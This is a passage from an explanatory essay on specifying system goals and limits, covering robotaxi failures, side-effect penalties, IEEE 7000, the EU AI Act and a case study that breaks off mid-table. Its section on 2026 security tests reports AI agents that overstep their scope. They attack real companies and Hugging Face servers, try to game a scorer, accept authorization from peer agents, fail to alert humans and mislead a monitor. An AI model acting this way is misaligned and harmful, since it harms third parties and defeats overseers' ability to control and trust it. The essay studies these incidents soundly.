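Despite these failures, there is evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a comparison of 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The company produced the study, and the human figures depend on estimates of how many crashes go unreported, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such large differences. If the estimates are roughly right, taking the cars off the road because they sometimes block a fire engine would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

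The 56.7 million robotaxi miles are too few to compare deaths, because human drivers in the United States kill only somewhat more than one person per 100 million miles. Crash rates also leave out the time a fire crew loses behind a stationary car, which has to be measured separately.

A fleet can also have a good average safety record despite a serious fault. According to the law firm's report that Cruise published, the October crash was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. In its recall, Cruise estimated that the same fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of driving five million miles without such a collision is between 61% and 95%, so the company's clean record was weak evidence that the fault did not exist. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so if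 every car had run the same software, the estimate would imply between 30,000 and 300,000 such collisions annually.

### Situations that nobody listed

According to Koopman, Cruise's staff answered criticism of the design with terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" for the idea that the car should have kept track of a pedestrian through such an impact, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case". The serious argument behind this is that streets produce endless combinations of people, vehicles and accidents, so no team can list them all. A team that tried might neglect common cases while working on bizarre ones.

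Koopman replies that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. Rare events that a robotaxi did not cause will happen around it, and it has to respond sensibly to most of them. Goal models strengthen this reply, because engineers only need to foresee that a person might be under the car, and they can do that without foreseeing the Nissan. This can happen in many ordinary ways. A child can crawl after a ball, a cyclist can slip on a wet road, or a drunk man can fall asleep in the street. A single obstacle in the goal model covers all of these, and cases nobody has thought of.

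Van Lamsweerde and Letier also define when a list of obstacles is complete. It is complete if the known facts about the setting, together with the absence of every listed obstacle, guarantee the goal:

¬O₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Oₙ ∧ Dom ⊨ G

This test is demanding, but it is only as reliable as the facts in Dom. If Uber's engineers had included "pedestrians cross at crosswalks" among those facts, they could have proved their list complete even though it left out Herzberg, who was crossing outside a crosswalk.

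Designers can set a default action for situations that the list doesn't cover and the software can't interpret. The obvious default is to stay still, which would have spared the woman in San Francisco from being dragged, but is also what Waymo's cars did at the dark traffic lights. A car should stay still if a person may be under it, even if it blocks a lane, but it should move if it is at a dark junction where nobody is hurt and a fire engine is waiting behind it. A rule to stop whenever the software is uncertain doesn't distinguish between these situations.

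## AI agents that exceed their task

The designers of a robotaxi can list what the car may do after a collision, but people who give a task to an AI agent usually describe only the result they want. The agent is a program that uses a language model to choose the steps and software tools to carry them out. The request becomes the specification, although the user may not have thought of it that way.

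Suppose a housing officer asks an agent to send 400 rent letters by Friday. The address file is locked, but the agent can read an old email that contains a colleague's password. The officer said nothing about passwords. She could have told the agent to use only her own account. The agent might infer that it shouldn't use the colleague's password, as most new employees would. Or the council's IT staff could prevent it from doing so by requiring a code from the colleague's phone at every login.

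A stated limit covers only what somebody thought of. A limit the model infers depends on its judgement, and an enforced limit works only if the barrier has no gaps. The officer did not specify the agent's scope of authority: which systems, accounts and money it may use, what side effects it may cause, who may extend its permissions, and when it has to stop and ask. For an agent, the scope of authority is an end-use requirement as important as the result.

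### Penalties for side effects

Researchers first tried to supply unstated limits with a formula. Amodei, Olah and colleagues posed the problem in 2016 in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example was a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. An objective that mentions only the box gives the vase no weight, and no designer can write a separate penalty for every object in every room. They therefore suggested a general penalty for changing the surroundings. The robot would maximise

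R − β · d(s, s′)

where R is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world that the robot has brought about, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how much worse or different s is, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

If d counted every difference, the robot could hardly move a chair. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a more selective measure in 2018, called relative reachability, which counts lost possibilities:

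d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(ρ(s′, x) − ρ(s, x), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and ρ(s, x) measures how easily the robot can get from state s to state x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Moving a chair brings a small penalty because the robot can put it back, but breaking a vase brings a larger one because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

A grid of two rows and three columns is enough to show the effect. The robot starts in the top left square and has to reach the top right. A vase stands in the square between them, and the robot breaks it by driving over it. The robot gets 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for each move. There are 11 possible states. The vase is whole in five of them, one for each square the robot can occupy without breaking it, and broken in the other six. To keep the sum simple, ρ is 1 for any state the robot can still reach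 and 0 otherwise, and the penalty applies once, at the end.

The robot can reach all 11 states while the vase is whole but only six once it is broken, so d = 5/11, or about 0.45. With β = 10, the two routes compare as follows.

| Route | Moves | Points without the penalty | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the vase | 2 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Around it by the bottom row | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

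Without the penalty, the robot breaks the vase to save two moves. The penalty makes it go around, even though nobody told it to avoid vases. If the penalty's weight, β, were below 4.4, the robot would still drive straight through the vase.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a related penalty in 2020, attainable utility preservation. They gave the agent a set of extra goals that it does not pursue, and measured how much each action changes its ability to achieve them. Apart from a scaling factor, the agent maximises

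R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at extra goal i after taking action a in state s, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ is the weight. In small gridworlds, the penalty prevented many side effects even when the extra goals were randomly generated. The vertical bars mean the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that picks up a colleague's password breaks nothing but could then do better at almost any goal, so the penalty would treat getting the password as a large effect. Relative reachability would not, because it counts only losses.

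### The choice of baseline

Both formulas depend on the baseline they compare the world with. The simplest baseline is the world as it was at the start. If the owner throws the vase away while the robot is working, the robot loses 4.5 points for something it did not do, so it would gain by taking up to four extra moves to stop her. Krakovna and colleagues called this behavior interference.

Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the robot had never acted. The owner would have thrown the vase away anyway, so the robot has no reason to stop her. But suppose the vase is about to fall off a shelf and the robot earns a reward for catching it. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so if the penalty counts every difference from the baseline, the robot does best by catching the vase, collecting the reward and then dropping it.

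To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the robot holds the vase, doing nothing leaves it whole, so dropping it counts as a side effect. But under this baseline, a robot that has already broken something gains nothing by repairing it, and the designers have to simulate the future to catch delayed harm. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as it is for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

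### Guessing what the designer left out

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from the designer's written objective and treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer wrote it with certain environments in mind, and it is informative only about those. If w̃ stands for the weights the designer wrote and w for the weights that would express what she really wants, the method assumes that

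P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(κ · w · φ(w̃))

Here φ(w̃) lists how much of each feature the robot encounters in the training environment when it follows w̃, and κ measures how carefully the designer chose the weights. She is more likely to choose weights that produce behaviour she likes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w.

In one of their examples, a designer trains a robot on land with grass and dirt paths, and the robot later comes across lava. Suppose that in training it crosses 2 squares of grass, 8 of path and none of lava. Then

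w · φ(w̃) = 2 w_grass + 8 w_path + 0 w_lava

The weight of lava cancels out, so the written objective gives no information on whether lava is harmless or disastrous. A cautious planner evaluates routes under many plausible weights, including very bad ones for lava, and takes one that does well even in the worst case. The robot avoids the lava because its designer never considered it, and it would avoid a harmless patch of sand for the same reason.

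These methods are now mainly of historical interest. They worked in gridworlds and simple games, where a program can represent the whole environment and simulate what happens next. This isn't possible for the internet, because nobody can list its states or say exactly what it would look like if an agent had done nothing. The penalties also don't depend on whether people object to a change, and most useful tasks change something permanently.

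### Limits in writing

Developers now rely mostly on written rules, training, permissions and monitoring. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has included rules for agents. An agent and its user should agree on a scope. This covers the goals, limits on how the agent may pursue them, acceptable side effects such as spending money or sharing data, when the agent must ask for approval, and a time or condition for ending the work. In routine tasks, context can settle much of this. For the rent letters, the scope might limit the agent to the officer's own account and £400 for postage, rule out other contact with tenants, and require it to stop at five on Friday.

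Under a separate rule in the Model Spec, an agent should act only if it is confident that any side effects will be small, easy to reverse and in the user's interest, and it should tell the user about them. The rule expresses older technical ideas in words. Relative reachability was designed to favour reversible actions, and an agent that asks when it is unsure treats its instructions as incomplete evidence, as inverse reward design does. A language model can apply such a rule to situations that nobody has modelled, but no calculation guarantees that it will.

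### Security tests without a stated scope

In 2026, several security tests showed how such limits fail. The tests addressed a legitimate need. To choose the right safeguards before releasing a model, a developer has to know how well the model can attack computer systems. The developer therefore runs the model with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that is supposed to be sealed.

On 30 July the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents that it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the task as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

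| Model | What it attacked | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that shared a name with the fictional target | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Users of a public registry of Python software | Its malicious package ran on 15 real systems, and it entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | A company with no connection to the test | It broke in, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
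| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties | It broke in after it was unable to abort its task |

The prompts described a simulation without internet access but didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, the machines were connected to the internet. In effect, the developers had relied on a domain assumption, that no real systems were within reach, instead of stating the scope. The omission did no harm as long as that assumption was true.

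In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It thought a prompt that clearly defined the scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The company then tested this explanation by re-running the models from points in the original records with altered evidence, and the results differed between models.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The limit was unstated, and stating it would have helped.

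Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has since withdrawn its July explanation and attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. The internal model may have stopped only by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the re-runs.

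In another case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's tests that July did include a stated limit. They used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a secret "flag". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed only one specified weakness in each program and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI also assumed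 that the agents could reach neither the internet nor one another.

Both assumptions were false. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company found no effect on its customers' data.

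Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The specification gave the goal of finding the flag and a method for finding it, but no instructions for what an agent should do if it could not.

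The agents' written reasoning shows that many had correctly inferred the limits of their authority. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that when agents expressed ethical concerns, those concerns rarely changed what they did. A few agents declined to take part. The investigators used AI to search records too large to read and warn that it made errors, but the quotations are clear enough to rule out a simple misunderstanding.

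A clearer prompt would therefore probably not have been enough, and three further facts about the case point the same way.

The scoring did not match the instructions, because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct. Many agents had already found the correct flag by cheating, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check, which OpenAI was not using. Threatening a low score for breaking a limit may also lead an agent to treat the limit as part of the scoring and look for a way around it.

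Training had rewarded agents for exceeding their intended limits. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to publish a post with a specific time, using a page that had no time setting. The agent found it had far more control over the machine than anyone intended, used that control to change the time, and received a reward. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the incident. A sentence in a prompt then has to counteract habits that thousands of rewards have strengthened.

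The agents also accepted permission from the wrong source. One paused because the user had asked it to attack a test program, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, noting that "GO authorization" had arrived. The scope set limits but did not establish who could change them. The agents also had no one to alert. One that considered it reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

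### How often agents leave their scope

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test in which the prompt states a scope and the only solution lies outside it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. These figures are the most direct evidence that stating a limit does not ensure that an agent respects it. They do not measure how often agents leave their scope in ordinary work, because in every run the agent had to either fail or violate the limit. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation.

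The share of agents that joined the attack in the Hugging Face incident depends heavily on which agents are counted. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it. But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. Agents with solvable tasks had little reason to look for the board, and any agent that found it saw hundreds of others already at work.

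The software and instructions a model runs with also make a large difference to how often it exceeds its task. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its scope on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get, which tell it to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. This suggests that written limits can greatly reduce such behavior even in a model that breaks some of them. However, the experiment changed the software and instructions together, so it doesn't show how much the instructions contributed, and OpenAI does not give the baseline rate.

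None of these measurements existed before the incidents. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in pre-release tests, but the tests did not show how severe it could become. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real and also had no intended solution within its scope.

### Requirements after the incidents

Both companies have changed their requirements for tests as well as for models. OpenAI is building more isolated environments. It also now requires automatic monitoring of a model's reasoning when the model uses tools in training or testing, if it is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has added a faulty exercise with no permitted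 solution to its pre-release tests, and it requires outside partners to meet set conditions before they run its unreleased models without safeguards. METR is to investigate the four Claude incidents independently.

These external measures can also fail. One kind of monitor Anthropic tried on the old records would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. An OpenAI security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test that was using the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI is now setting out who may halt a run and who may approve restarting it.

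For the models, OpenAI lists requirements that the original tests lacked. An agent should stay within its original task and permissions even if it comes across passwords or persuasive peers. It should distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them. When a task is broken or impossible, it should ask for clarification or stop safely. To train this behavior, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded.

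Safe stopping is the hardest of these to specify, because a model rewarded for stopping may learn to give up on tasks that are merely difficult. Someone has to know which tasks are impossible, and for ExploitGym this is unclear. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, but only 22% of the tasks had gone unsolved by every OpenAI model. The scorer accepted a correct flag however an agent had obtained it, so models may have cheated on some impossible tasks that count as solved.

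## Procedures in IEEE 7000 and the EU AI Act

In the security tests of 2026, developers wrote down many of their agents' limits only after the agents had crossed them. Two texts set out steps for finding such limits before anyone builds a system: IEEE 7000, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and the AI Act, a European Union law that binds companies and public bodies. A team that follows the standard has to ask what it ought to build, while a company under the AI Act mostly starts from a purpose it has already chosen and examines the risks.

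### From a concept to ranked values

IEEE approved the standard in June 2021 after five years of work, and ISO and IEC adopted it the following year. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), sets out processes but leaves the choice of values to its users. Its opening pages state that following the processes cannot guarantee an ethical system, and it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain how the steps fit together. Both belonged to the group that wrote the standard, so they know the method well but have a stake in it.

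The team starts with a concept of operations, a broad description of what the system will do, for whom and where. For example, a public clinic whose phone line jams every morning at eight might consider a triage chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and directs them to an emergency department, a same-day appointment, a later appointment or self-care advice. The team would spend time in the waiting room and list everyone the chatbot could affect, including receptionists, carers who write for someone else and patients without a smartphone. The standard works best when the setting is known, as it is here. ISO/IEC/IEEE give medical-advice chat as a suitable use of it, and a multipurpose computer chip as a less suitable one. The developer of a general language model is more like the chip maker, so the clinic and its supplier would have to do this work themselves.

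Stakeholders and the team then answer three questions, each from a different moral theory:

- Utilitarianism: if many people used the system, which values would gain and which would suffer? Patients might get through faster, but those who write badly might get worse advice.
- Virtue ethics: how would the system affect people's character in the long run? Patients might learn to exaggerate, because a worse symptom brings an earlier appointment.
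- Duty ethics: which principles does the team think important enough to preserve in society? One might be that a sick person can always speak to another person.

The team groups the answers into core values, which people want for their own sake, and value qualities, the forms a core value takes in this setting. It then uses law and philosophy to fill gaps in the answers. For example, a patient who cares about privacy may object to the clinic selling her data but not think of every principle in European data protection law.

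Designers of contact-tracing apps faced the same choice between a ready-made list of values and what stakeholders say. Spiekermann and Winkler prefer to start from stakeholders. They describe students in Vienna who analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. One group, which had read a list that included privacy, named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group, which had read no list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, concluded that helpfulness was the most important value. The groups differed in both the list and the visit, so the visit may have mattered more than the list. The team also checks its values against the law later, which could give privacy more weight again.

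Managers and stakeholder representatives rank the core values by seven criteria. The criteria include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the priorities. Amsterdam completed several impact assessments for its welfare model, but the city could hardly have claimed that stakeholders agreed, because the Participation Council had asked it to stop.

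Ranking values does not determine how much of one to give up for another. If the clinic ranks safety above access, it still hasn't decided how many patients may wait an extra day to prevent one missed emergency. Spiekermann and Winkler write that teams do not treat core values as trade-offs. But the clinic has a fixed number of appointments, so it will trade one value for another even if nobody writes down the rate. Top management also evaluates how important each value is, so a value that patients name can still be ranked last.

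### From a value to a testable requirement

Suppose access to care ranks near the top, and patients have said that for them it means reaching a person. The team turns this into an ethical value requirement, the standard's term for a technical or organisational requirement that serves a value. Spiekermann and Winkler want such requirements to have precise adjectives or even thresholds that someone can test. The team then asks what could stop the clinic from meeting the requirement, much as in obstacle analysis, and adds a control for each threat. It records each of these steps in a value register, so anyone can trace a button on the screen back to the value behind it. Part of the clinic's register might look like this, with invented figures:

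| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Core value | Access to care |
| Value quality | A patient can reach a person |
| Ethical value requirement | During opening hours, at least 95% of patients who ask for a member of staff get one within five minutes, without giving a reason |
| Threat: the chatbot misses the request | Control: a button on every screen; the chatbot recognises 98% of test phrases in the clinic's four main languages |
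| Threat: too few staff at eight o'clock | Control: two receptionists answer chats until ten |
| Threat: the patient has no smartphone | Control: phone calls join the same queue |

The clinic can use its logs to check whether it meets the requirement. If 200 patients ask to speak to a person in a month and 15 wait longer than five minutes, only 92.5% reach someone in time, and the clinic has not met the requirement. Because the chatbot affects people's health, the team would also estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and record the remaining risk.

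Only some of these controls are software. An article in In Compliance Magazine argues for the standard using the case of Quintana, a hospital patient whose family learned through a robotic device that he was dying. It suggests that location software could have alerted relatives before the device entered his room, so that they could object. An organisational requirement that doctors give such news in person would be simpler.

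Spiekermann and Winkler also expect an organisation using the method to choose partners who will give it access to their systems. A clinic whose chatbot runs on a large company's language model is unlikely to get such access.

### Who must do what under the AI Act

EU lawmakers placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Annex I covers products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

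Most of the duties depend on a system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as the provider describes them in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A provider can't call the chatbot a general health guide in the instructions and sell it to clinics as a triage tool, because the sales material also helps define the intended purpose. Otherwise the provider is largely free to choose the purpose. The main exceptions are practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring.

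The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a mother might describe her baby's fever to a chatbot meant for adult patients.

| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management: find and estimate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then reduce them | Provider | Throughout the system's life |
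| Technical file | Provider | Before the system goes on the market, with updates |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems | Before first use, with updates |

The provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and inform the organisations that will use the system. It tests the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. The risk management duty covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce.

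Two entries in the technical file are directly relevant to omissions. The provider must record "what the system is designed to optimise for", along with its main design choices and assumptions. It must also describe the "foreseeable unintended outcomes" and the sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. An honest provider would therefore have recorded that the American care-management software predicted cost. Authorities can demand the file, but patients have no right to read it. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance.

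The impact assessment covers how an organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect, what harm they face, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if the harm occurs. The clinic could write all this without talking to a patient. By contrast, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe, says that project teams and stakeholders should assess the harms and design the remedies together.

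The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's text. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. They do not cover a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change, and the original Act gave them until 2 August 2030.

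The clinic's deadline and duties depend on how the Act classifies its chatbot. Annex III lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. A chatbot that only books ordinary appointments might instead be high-risk as a medical device, if it needs outside certification. The later date would then apply, and the clinic would not need the fundamental rights assessment, which covers only uses in Annex III.

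### A chatbot that scores well when patients give up

Suppose the chatbot does fall under Annex III, and its supplier optimises it for the share of conversations that end without using staff time. The search compares a version that asks 6 questions with one that asks 20 (both figures are invented).

| Per 1,000 patients | 6 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Get an appointment or reach staff | 600 | 480 |
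| Accept advice on self-care | 350 | 340 |
| Give up | 50 | 180 |
| Count as ending without staff | 400 | 520 |

The longer version scores higher, although it gives useful advice to fewer people. Its whole advantage comes from patients who give up, who are counted as successes because nobody wrote a constraint against it.

Under IEEE 7000, the team would have had to ask a wide range of stakeholders about harms before settling the objective. A patient with a migraine or poor eyesight would probably have mentioned long questionnaires. The requirement about reaching a person would also have led the team to consider what happens to somebody who gives up before asking for one. The clinic might even have decided to hire two more receptionists instead. But the standard only requires the team to ask about harms and doesn't guarantee a good answer. If the workshop had included only healthy, confident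 readers, or management had ranked efficiency first, the team could still have kept the 20 questions.

Under the AI Act, the supplier would have to write its objective in the technical file, where an inspector could notice the problem. It would also have to address the risk that a patient with chest pain gives up at question 12, because that is a foreseeable risk to health in ordinary use. If disabled patients gave up more often, discrimination would be a risk too. The supplier might respond by asking about chest pain first and making the screens easier to read, but keep most of the other questions. Someone with a painful but harmless rash would still give up, and the Act would probably not require a remedy. It also would not require anyone to ask whether the clinic should use a chatbot to save staff time.

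Australia's government gives its agencies a shorter set of expectations. *Design*, a stage in its AI standard, covers being clear about the problem, putting people at the centre and defining success clearly. An agency that took defining success seriously would have defined it as patients getting suitable care. But most of the harms listed on the page come from errors, misuse or malfunctions, and the chatbot has none of these.

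### Rules that a program can check

Once a team has written its requirements, it can use software to find those that contradict each other. One language for this covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, or SLEEC for short. A rule has the form "when X, do Y, unless Z" and may include a deadline. Two rules for the chatbot might be:

when ChestPainReported then AlertStaff within 2 minutes

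when PrivacyRequested then not AlertStaff unless consentGiven

A clinic chatbot's rules can each be reasonable alone and still conflict. If a patient asks for privacy, refuses consent and then reports chest pain, one rule requires the chatbot to alert staff and another forbids it. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) calls this a situational conflict, because it arises only in some situations. A vacuous conflict is worse, because the rule can never apply without a violation, as would happen if the clinic's privacy officer required the chatbot to delete every transcript when a chat ends and its lawyer forbade this.

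LEGOS-SLEEC finds such conflicts by translating the rules into logic and checking whether the system can satisfy them together. If it can't, the tool shows which rules conflict and in what situation. The clinic could then add "or emergencyLikely" after "unless consentGiven". This change would pass the check, but so would the opposite solution, so people still have to decide that a life matters more than privacy here.

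Silva Junior and colleagues extended the tool so that engineers can start from goals, including values such as autonomy, and have the software derive the rules. They tried it on a network of body sensors that monitors patients' health. The tool found that when a patient being tracked outdoors switches from full to partial monitoring, one rule requires the tracking to continue and another requires it to stop.

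Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then negotiated a solution in a single session. The engineer objected that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits them, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after the patient's change of consent. The tool worked as intended, but no patient took part, and the agreement overrode the patient's wish. One session with three people is also too little evidence to judge how well the method works elsewhere.

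*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) looks for conflicts between people's values instead of between rules. In its example, a factory tracks workers by GPS in dangerous areas. Each stakeholder attaches a value to that requirement, and software scores the conflict between two values from 0 (none) to 1 (greatest), based on how far apart they lie on a map by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The worker's freedom and the manager's authority score 0.55, which is in the top quarter of possible scores. The manager's authority and the product owner's concern for health score about 0.27. Pfister and colleagues intend the score only to help a team decide what to discuss first, which is sensible because the distance between "freedom" and "authority" is the same whether the factory keeps the location data for a minute or ten years.

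Neither program would have found the fault in the chatbot's 20 questions, because both compare only what people have written down.

### Trials of the method

Most of the evidence on value-based engineering comes from the people who developed it. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) draws on one of four case studies, conducted with a telemedicine start-up. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) studied how people used the three moral theories to plan a digital toy, a food-delivery app and a telemedicine system. The theories led participants to identify more values, a wider variety of them, and more original ones, such as human contact.

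Spiekermann and Winkler give figures from an earlier working paper on three case studies. Each stakeholder identified 16 to 19 values on average. For the telemedicine start-up, students of innovation management found 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 ways it could promote them. Across the three cases, participants detected ten times as many harms to values as with ordinary development approaches.

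People who are asked to look for harms can be expected to find more of them. The counts don't show how many of the harms were likely or serious, and a long list can make the one that matters easy to miss. The figures also cover only the planning stage, so value-based engineering, like value-sensitive design, still lacks a fair comparison of finished products.

The case studies offer some evidence about what happens in companies. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said the method would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. At the telemedicine company, the team applied the method after management had fixed the business purpose, and management was then less willing to change its plans. This is a problem because the method's main advantage over the AI Act is that it has teams question the purpose.

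There is even less research on how to turn abstract values into concrete requirements. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (Stiehle, Funke and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent systematic review that found only two studies on this.

### The paperwork objection

Both procedures produce records, but a team can write these without changing the product. The chatbot's supplier could list "patient does not complete the questionnaire" as a foreseeable outcome, rate the risk as low and keep all 20 questions. An auditor who checks only that the file is complete would find nothing missing.

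The documents can also become too long for anyone to read critically. The template for the preliminary risk analysis alone is about 130 pages long in the proposal by Leslie and colleagues. They designed it as an interactive form that generates a report and adjusts later work to the level of risk, which would help. But a small clinic would probably still give the form to a consultant, who knows less about its patients than its own staff do.

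Experience with another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, suggests that specific legal duties can change products. Stiehle and colleagues examined around 650 pages of compliance reports from Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking and Meta and found 15 kinds of technical measure, such as letting users uninstall a platform's default apps. That law lists fairly precisely what the companies must and must not do, whereas the AI Act leaves much more to the provider's judgement. Even so, the overall effects of the Digital Markets Act remain unclear, and investigations into non-compliance continue.

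Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real". The amendments do remove some paperwork. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), firms with fewer than 750 employees can now use simplified technical documentation if they also stay under certain financial limits, and providers no longer have to follow an official template for their monitoring plans.

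A shorter file is not necessarily worse. The most useful entry in the chatbot's file would be the line that states its objective, provided that a clinic manager or an inspector reads it and asks what happens to patients who give up.

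## How requirements are set in practice

Researchers, journalists or investigators reconstructed the systems described so far in detail, often after something had gone wrong. Most projects have no such record, so learning how ordinary teams decide what a system should do requires watching them work or asking them afterwards.

### A credit score in place of a good lead

Passi and Barocas observed how requirements were set at a large American e-commerce company, which they call DataVector. One of them worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017 and carried out more than 50 interviews. The project they describe was for a subsidiary, CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor or short credit histories, and sells those details to car dealers as "leads".

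CarCorp wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the potential buyer's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the potential buyer could get a loan, then changed the definition each time they met an obstacle.

| A good lead is someone who | Obstacle |
|---|---|
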